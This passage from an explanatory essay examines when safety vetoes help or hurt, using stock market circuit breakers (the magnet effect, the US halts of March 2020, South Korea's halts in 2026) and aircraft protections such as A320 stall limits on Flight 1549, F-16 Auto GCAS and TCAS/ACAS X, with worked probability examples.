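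Investors also had other reasons to sell. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) explains that a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and that some analysts expected them to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. Prices might well have fallen that week even without a circuit breaker. How fast they fell after each pause is stronger evidence against the rule, since investors had just had 15 minutes to calm down.

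### Why a limit can attract sellers

Many traders suspect that a circuit breaker draws prices towards its limit, which they call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the index is down 6%, one point from closure. If they wait and the market stays open, they expect to gain g from a better price. If it closes first, they lose L because they cannot sell until tomorrow. When q is the chance of closure, waiting is worth (1 − q)g − qL, so they should sell at once if

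q > g/(g + L).

If L is nine times g, they should sell once q, the chance of closure, exceeds 10%. Their sale pushes the index down slightly, which raises q for everyone else. Some of the others then pass their own thresholds and sell too, which raises q again. None of them needs to panic or think that shares are overpriced. The process stops if enough buyers arrive to absorb the sales.

Traders change their behaviour when they know the market has a halt rule, whereas an obstacle doesn't move closer because a car has a braking rule. Ray's term Γ covers what a system does after a veto, so it doesn't include this change, which comes before one. A regulator who counts how often the index fell 7% in the past may therefore underestimate how often a 7% limit will close the market. A monitor's error rates from before deployment may not hold if the people or systems it watches can adapt to it.

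### A model without panic

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows that a magnet effect can arise even without panic or hidden information. In its model, two groups trade a stock and a riskless bond during one day. They know each other's views but disagree about how fast the stock's final payout will grow. Each group maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth at the end of the day, so neither will accept any risk of losing everything. If the price falls by a set percentage from the start of the day, the stock market closes until the payout.

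While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra stock. The price S is an average of the optimists' valuation, S₁, and the pessimists' valuation, S₂, weighted by their shares of total wealth, w₁ and w₂:

S = 1 / (w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂).

Once the market closes, nobody can adjust their holdings. An optimist with debts could then lose everything, so the optimists sell enough stock beforehand to repay their loans. The pessimists must then put all their wealth into the stock, which they will do only at their own valuation. The closing price is therefore the lower of the two valuations, however little the pessimists own.

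For example, suppose the optimists value the stock at $100 and own 80% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $98.50. The price is about $99.70 if the market stays open and $98.50 if it closes, a difference of 1.2%. Investors who foresee this drop pay less for the stock before its price reaches the limit.

Chen and colleagues worked through a case with a 5% limit and a payout whose daily volatility is 3%. Near the limit, the circuit breaker raises the stock's volatility from about 3% to 6% a quarter of the way through the day, and to 4.5% three quarters of the way through. The increase is largest when the pessimists own little, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

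Higher volatility makes the limit easier to hit. For example, in a trading day of six and a half hours, a price that is 1% above the limit and moves at random has roughly a 23% chance of hitting it within 30 minutes if daily volatility is 3%, and a 42% chance if daily volatility is 4.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on data from before a circuit breaker existed may set the limit too tight.

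In the model, the circuit breaker also has the benefit of making daily price moves above 6.5% less common, though it makes moves of 4.5% to 6.5% more common. But the model leaves out the panic and missing information that halts are supposed to remedy, so it cannot show whether a halt is worthwhile overall. The result also depends on the optimists having to give up their debts. In a variant where the payout can change only by a limited amount, a circuit breaker can raise prices and reduce volatility if the optimists are rich enough.

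The final version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that a circuit breaker can raise or lower investors' overall welfare. According to Kim's (2025) summary, welfare generally falls but can rise when many of the traders are irrational speculators.

### The four US halts of March 2020

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes. Each pause can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The pandemic set off the 7% halt four times in March 2020. The times and figures below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and their industry advisers wrote at the SEC's request.

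| Date | Trading stopped | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell past 7% on all four days and settled at levels unrelated to either limit. On March 11, the index also fell 6.07% without reaching 7%.

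However, the days with halts are a poor test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after index futures had hit their own limit overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell. The late fall on March 16 began about 35 minutes before the close, just as the 13% pause stopped applying. March 18 was the only day when the index slid towards the limit for a couple of hours.

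The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which would close the market for the day as China's 7% limit did. L, the loss from being unable to sell, is much smaller for a 15-minute pause than for a closure until the next day, which may be why the American halts caused no obvious rush to sell.

The evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. The stock exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports on a study by Chen and his co-authors of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a limit, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster the closer the limit was, as the model predicts. But markets are usually volatile during a steep fall, so this pattern doesn't prove that the limit caused the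 extra volatility.

The evidence on trading after the halts is more favourable. WFE found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased, although Investment Executive reports that the same study found wider gaps between buying and selling prices. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found wider gaps, along with higher volatility, immediately after trading resumed. But it found more trading and more purchases of the hardest-hit stocks too, and those purchases support the argument that a pause brings in buyers.

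The working group credits the halts with calming the market, because volatility soon fell. But volatility usually falls after the first minutes of a trading day, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". If so, all four halts were wrongful vetoes. Each one stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, but every S&P 500 stock was trading again within half an hour.

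### Three decades of retuning

US exchanges have changed the index, the limits and the length of the halts several times.

| Approved | Index | Falls that stop trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 and 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow | Same points | 30 and 60 minutes |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 and 60 minutes |
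| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The first limits were set in points, so they became stricter as the Dow rose. The 250-point limit fell from 12% of the index to less than 4% by early 1997. The exchanges then raised the limits but still set them in points. On October 27, 1997, a fall of only 4.54% caused the first halt. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the index hit the second limit, which closed the market for the day.

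SEC staff concluded that the limits were far too tight. The Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff saw little sign that the market was running out of buyers. According to the working group's history, the short distance between the two limits and the threat of closure at the second may have encouraged selling after the first halt. China's two limits were similarly close together 18 years later.

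The exchanges switched to wider, percentage-based limits, but these did not halt trading in the crash of May 6, 2010. The Dow fell about 9% within minutes and rebounded without reaching the 10% limit. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash began just after 2:30 p.m., when the first-level halt ceased to apply. The exchanges responded by lowering the limits, extending the hours in which halts apply, and measuring falls with the broader S&P 500. They also shortened the halts, which reduces both the harm from a wrongful halt and the incentive to sell before one.

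After March 2020, the futures exchange CME began reopening index futures five minutes before stocks. Stock traders can now see a market price before they resume, which makes the pause more informative without changing the limits.

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee, citing China's experience, proposed raising the first US limit from 7% to 10%. The index fell that far on only one of the four days in March 2020. A 10% limit might still have caused more than one halt, because the 7% halts may have changed how far prices fell.

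Nobody can observe how prices would have moved without a market-wide halt. Engineers can rerun a rejected program, and analysts can compare a fund's price with the value of its holdings, but a market-wide halt stops trading in the holdings too. Researchers have to infer the missing prices from a model, other days or the minutes before the halt, and they have few halts to study.

Regulators face a similar problem when they choose the limit. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) treats early selling as a run, like a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to. A regulator cannot distinguish such a run from selling on real bad news, so the best limit depends on how likely each is. This is the problem of estimating p in the earlier formula for when a veto is worthwhile.

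### South Korea's repeated halts

South Korea has recently had far more halts than the United States. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), its circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% and again when it falls 15%, and a ten-minute auction follows each halt. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The KOSPI had only six such halts before 2026, based on the counts in Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The tenth halt of 2026 was on November 6, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

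That halt began at 9:03 a.m., after technology shares had fallen on Wall Street. Investors therefore knew the main news before the market opened, which weakens the argument that they needed time to learn it. Some may still have needed time to find collateral.

Prices have behaved differently after different halts. Financial News (2026) reported on the afternoon of March 9 that the decline had eased once trading resumed. By July, according to Financial News (2026), prices no longer reliably rebounded on the next trading day, as they often had before. Neither pattern shows what effect a halt had, since prices can recover or keep falling without one.

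Kim's study of Korean index futures, which predates the 2026 halts, found signs of a magnet effect. Volatility and the chance of a further fall rose as prices neared the limit. The increase was steeper close to the limit on the KOSDAQ, the country's secondary market. Like the American futures data, these results cannot fully separate the effect of the limit from that of a falling market.

South Korea also has a narrower check called a sidecar, which suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes. On the KOSPI, it applies when index futures move 5% in either direction for at least a minute. In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, Im (2026) counts 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008. Market experts told Im that the rules, which date from 2001, need revising. A price move alone doesn't show whether the market is breaking down, futures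 and shares are briefly out of line, or one large trade has upset the balance of orders.

Chen recommends wider limits for more volatile markets, which would reduce the number of halts in a year like 2026. But a limit that widened automatically with volatility would also be widest during a real panic. Chen also recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone, which avoids this problem.

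## Aircraft systems that limit or take over from the pilot

An aircraft can't stop while someone reviews a veto, so a system that overrides the pilot has to leave it flying safely. The three systems described here differ in how much control they take from the pilot. The computers on Airbus airliners limit what the pilot's controls can do, a system on the F-16 fighter takes control for a few seconds, and the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners gives instructions to climb or descend but leaves the flying to the pilots.

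### Stall protection on Flight 1549

A wing produces more lift as it meets the oncoming air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack. Beyond a certain angle, the airflow breaks away from the wing, lift drops sharply and the aircraft stalls. On the Airbus A320, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into commands to the control surfaces. In their normal mode, they keep the angle of attack below a maximum, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. This limit also lets the pilot demand as much lift as possible in an emergency without having to judge where the stall begins.

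The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) examines how this protection affected US Airways Flight 1549. On January 15, 2009, the A320 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

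The captain of Flight 1549 immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives a generator, without waiting for the checklist. Without it, the NTSB found, the flight computers would have left their normal mode, and the crew would have lost the protection that mode provides. Airbus had designed the checklist for losing both engines on the assumption that this would happen above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time. Flight 1549 was at about 3,000 feet, and the crew completed only about a third of the list, never reaching the step for starting the unit. Nothing enforced the order of the checklist, but software that did so would have blocked an action that was better than the standard one.

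The captain meant to stay safely above the lowest recommended speed, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft was at or slightly below it for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 feet. A slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight, so the protection was active from 150 feet down. Below 100 feet the captain pulled the stick back to raise the nose and soften the landing (the flare), and held it fully back for the last two seconds.

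A simulation by Airbus showed that the computers weakened the aircraft's response to these inputs. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, although the maximum for its weight and flap setting was 17.5°. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes a technical account that attributes the weaker response to a "phugoid damping" term in the software. A phugoid is a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly exchanges height for speed and back. Damping it is useful in a long glide but probably achieves little in the last two seconds of a landing.

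The 17.5° limit itself therefore blocked nothing. What held the nose down was a precaution that began to act about 3.5° inside the limit.

### What the weaker response cost

The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, on a path 3.4° below the horizontal. Its certification for landing on water had assumed a path of 0.5°. The NTSB concluded that the low speed led to high angles of attack, which contributed to the difficulty of flaring, the high descent rate and the fuselage damage. It also warned that slowing into the protection mode can make it harder to flare even when some margin remains.

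The NTSB did not estimate how much softer the landing would have been with a full response. It recommended teaching pilots about the effect but did not ask Airbus to change the software. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states more bluntly that the protection "inhibited the flare".

A rough calculation suggests that the effect could have been substantial. Suppose a full response had added lift equal to 15% of the aircraft's weight during the last second (an invented figure). The descent would have slowed by

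0.15 × 32 ft/s² × 1 s ≈ 5 ft/s,

to about 7.7 feet per second. But the nose would also have been higher. It was 9.5° above the horizontal at touchdown, and another 3.5° would have taken it past the roughly 11° that the checklist recommends, so the tail might have hit harder. The veto may have been wrongful, but nobody has shown that the blocked response was better.

A higher speed would probably have helped more. In a simulator, pilots who knew the scenario in advance made 12 usable attempts at the landing. In eleven, the aircraft hit the water at an angle between 1.5° and 3.6°, about as steep as Flight 1549's or shallower. Only an Airbus test pilot met the 0.5° target, after approaching fast, levelling off a few feet above the water and letting the speed drop. At the speed recommended in the checklist, the protection would never have become active.

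On the A320, ground proximity alerts take priority over the spoken low-speed warning. Fifteen ground alerts sounded between 300 feet and touchdown, although the crew was landing on purpose, and they probably silenced the low-speed warning. This differs from the problem that studies of hospital alerts look for, in which wrongful alerts teach people to ignore correct ones. A separate checklist for landing on water told crews to switch the ground alerts off, and the NTSB recommended adding that step to the checklist this crew had used.

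### Limits that a pilot can push through

Boeing's 777 handles the same danger with a limit that the pilot can override. As the aircraft approaches a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull, but a pilot can still pull past the limit with enough force. The extra force makes an override deliberate, as does the password that doctors in Leuven must enter.

On Flight 1549, such a design might have let the captain use the remaining 3.5°. The heavier column might also have alerted him to the low speed, since the A320 gives no warning that a pilot can feel. But the design would also have let him exceed 17.5°. He told investigators that his attention had narrowed under the pressure and that he had not realised how slow the aircraft was. A pilot in that state who pulls as hard as possible could stall 50 feet above the water. The case is therefore a good argument for the hard limit on the angle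 of attack, but it also raises the question of whether the damping below that limit should apply so close to the ground.

### Taking control of an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it.

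Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* acknowledges that this order may seem counter-intuitive. It even looks wrong by the earlier formula for when a veto is worthwhile, because losing a pilot is so much worse than interrupting a manoeuvre that the system should act at the slightest sign of danger.

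But the formula assumes that the monitor stays on, and pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. Suppose one version would prevent 99% of crashes if left on, but annoys half the pilots into switching it off, while another would prevent 95% and annoys nobody. If the pilots who switch off the first version and those who leave it on would be equally likely to crash without it, that version prevents 49.5% of crashes and the second prevents 95%. An unnecessary pull-up can also disorient the pilot, which is dangerous.

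Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that earlier safety systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour, and that the developers decided a successful one had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the engineers used a pilot-activated recovery system to find out what pilots consider a nuisance. Such tests can show how long pilots are willing to delay a recovery. An automatic system that waits longer than that does not interrupt anything a pilot would have chosen to continue. In 1998 a US and Swedish team had already flown more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at mountainsides, partly to find out where such a system might interfere with normal missions.

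### The last moment at which recovery is possible

How late the system can wait depends mainly on how much height the pull-up uses. If an aircraft with its wings level dives at speed V and angle γ, and then pulls up at n times the force of gravity g, it loses a height of roughly

h = V²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g).

An aircraft flying at 200 m/s in a 30° dive descends at 100 m/s and needs about 137 metres of height to pull up at 5g. A system that waits until the last moment would intervene at about that height, and one that acts two seconds earlier would intervene at about 337 metres. The earlier system would interrupt every dive that the pilot intended to end between those heights, including unusual ones that no designer had imagined. The later system checks only whether there is still room to recover, so it doesn't need to recognise a manoeuvre as normal.

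A gentler recovery has to start sooner, and at 3g the aircraft needs 273 metres. Similarly, a weaker backup controller in the Simplex architecture makes the monitor block more commands. A system that only warned the pilot would also have to allow for reaction time. If the pilot took two seconds to respond, the warning would have to come at 337 metres even with a 5g pull-up. Auto GCAS can interfere less often because it can act without the pilot.

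Errors in the map or the predicted path also require extra height. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers had been adjusting the predictions, recoveries and height buffers since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. A better prediction allows a smaller buffer, so the system can act later and still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

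Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft after it entered service in late 2014. One was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the system was levelling the wings. Cases like this are unusually good evidence that an override was correct, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, estimates that it could prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind.

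Lockheed Martin doesn't report how many crashes the system failed to prevent or how many unwanted activations it had, so the system's miss rate and precision are unknown. If there were 100 unwanted activations alongside the 12 saves, precision would be only 11%. Even that would be a minor drawback if each unwanted activation took a few seconds and endangered nobody. The F-35 fighter received the system in 2019. In December 2026 Israel signed a contract to fit its F-16s with a system that detects an impending crash and takes over, according to Maariv (2026).

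### False alarms from straight-line predictions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), mandatory on large passenger and cargo aircraft, cannot take control from the pilot. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains its hand-written rules. TCAS obtains the distance and height of nearby aircraft by radio and projects every aircraft's path as a straight line. If these paths will soon bring the aircraft close together, it tells the pilot to climb or descend, allowing five seconds for a response.

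Pilots can disobey the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), sometimes with fatal results. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, a pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS called for a climb, and the aircraft collided with another whose pilot was obeying TCAS.

The straight-line assumption causes many false alarms. Suppose an airliner is 1,500 feet below another and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, but its pilot plans to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The airliner will stop climbing in 10 seconds, but TCAS has no information about the pilot's plan, so it calculates that the airliner will reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds.

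Over more than four years of US monitoring, 51% of TCAS's instructions to pilots came when aircraft were flying by sight with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. Another 15% came in the normal traffic pattern around airports, 12% on approaches to parallel runways and 6% when controllers were keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart. A few of these involved mistakes by pilots or controllers, but most were unwarranted. James Kuchar, who helps lead air traffic research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, says in the laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) that aircraft now fly close together more often than when engineers designed TCAS in the 1980s. Crews who switch TCAS to standby or to a mode that only points out traffic lose their last protection against a collision, but some do this in response to repeated false alarms, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for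 Advanced Air Mobility* (2026).

### Computing the alerts in ACAS X

To build ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, engineers model how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign a penalty to each outcome, rather than writing rules about when to alert. A near collision has a very high penalty and an alert a low one, with additional penalties for reversing or strengthening an instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. This takes about ten minutes and produces a table that the aircraft's computer checks every second. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the calculation allows for uncertainty about what will happen next, and the look-up for uncertainty about where the aircraft are now.

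When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best action is sometimes to wait until it becomes clearer which will pass above the other, a result that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. An alert now might send the pilot the wrong way, and leaves a 0.2% chance of collision. If the system waits a few seconds, 90% of such encounters resolve themselves. The other 10% need an alert with less time to spare, which leaves a 0.5% chance of collision. The expected penalty is therefore 30 for alerting now and 6 for waiting.

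| Decision | Encounters with an alert | Chance of collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 100% | 0.2% | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Wait, then alert if needed | 10% | 0.05% | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Waiting removes nine in ten alerts and makes a collision less likely. If the system waited so long that late alerts failed 10% of the time, the chance of collision would rise to 1% and the expected penalty to 101.

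When Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the systems in simulation, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the total number of alerts by 40%. (They also report a safety improvement of 54%, but that is approximately the share of the risk that remains.) Raising the threshold for an alert normally reduces false alarms but makes the system less safe. A better model can reduce false alarms and improve safety because it distinguishes dangerous encounters from harmless ones more accurately.

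| Planned, normally safe encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

ACAS X can also intervene less forcefully than TCAS. In one simulated encounter, TCAS instructed the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reversed the instruction to a climb. ACAS X issued only "Do not descend". The pilot probably did not intend to descend, so this veto hardly disrupted the flight.

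The increase on parallel runways occurred because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model. Even in an optimised system, a safe manoeuvre can still set off an alert if the model gives it a low probability. The developers looked for gaps in the model by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters and simulating rare ones, and they retuned the system over six rounds of tests.

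All these figures come from simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018, after ACAS X showed better safety and alert rates on several sets of simulated encounters. Lincoln Laboratory was still testing ACAS X in July 2025.

### When waiting is too risky

A monitor that waits until the last moment can attempt a recovery only once. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, this monitor loses one endangered aircraft in 100, while one that acts early enough to try again loses one in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent. The late monitor prevents as many crashes only if its single attempt is far more reliable.

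A safety monitor must also measure the right danger. At 150 feet, the computers on Flight 1549 could still prevent a stall, but the crew was too low to regain the speed needed for a gentle landing. Without engine power, they could have gained speed only by lowering the nose and losing height. A low-speed warning would have been most useful several hundred feet higher, well before the aircraft neared a stall.
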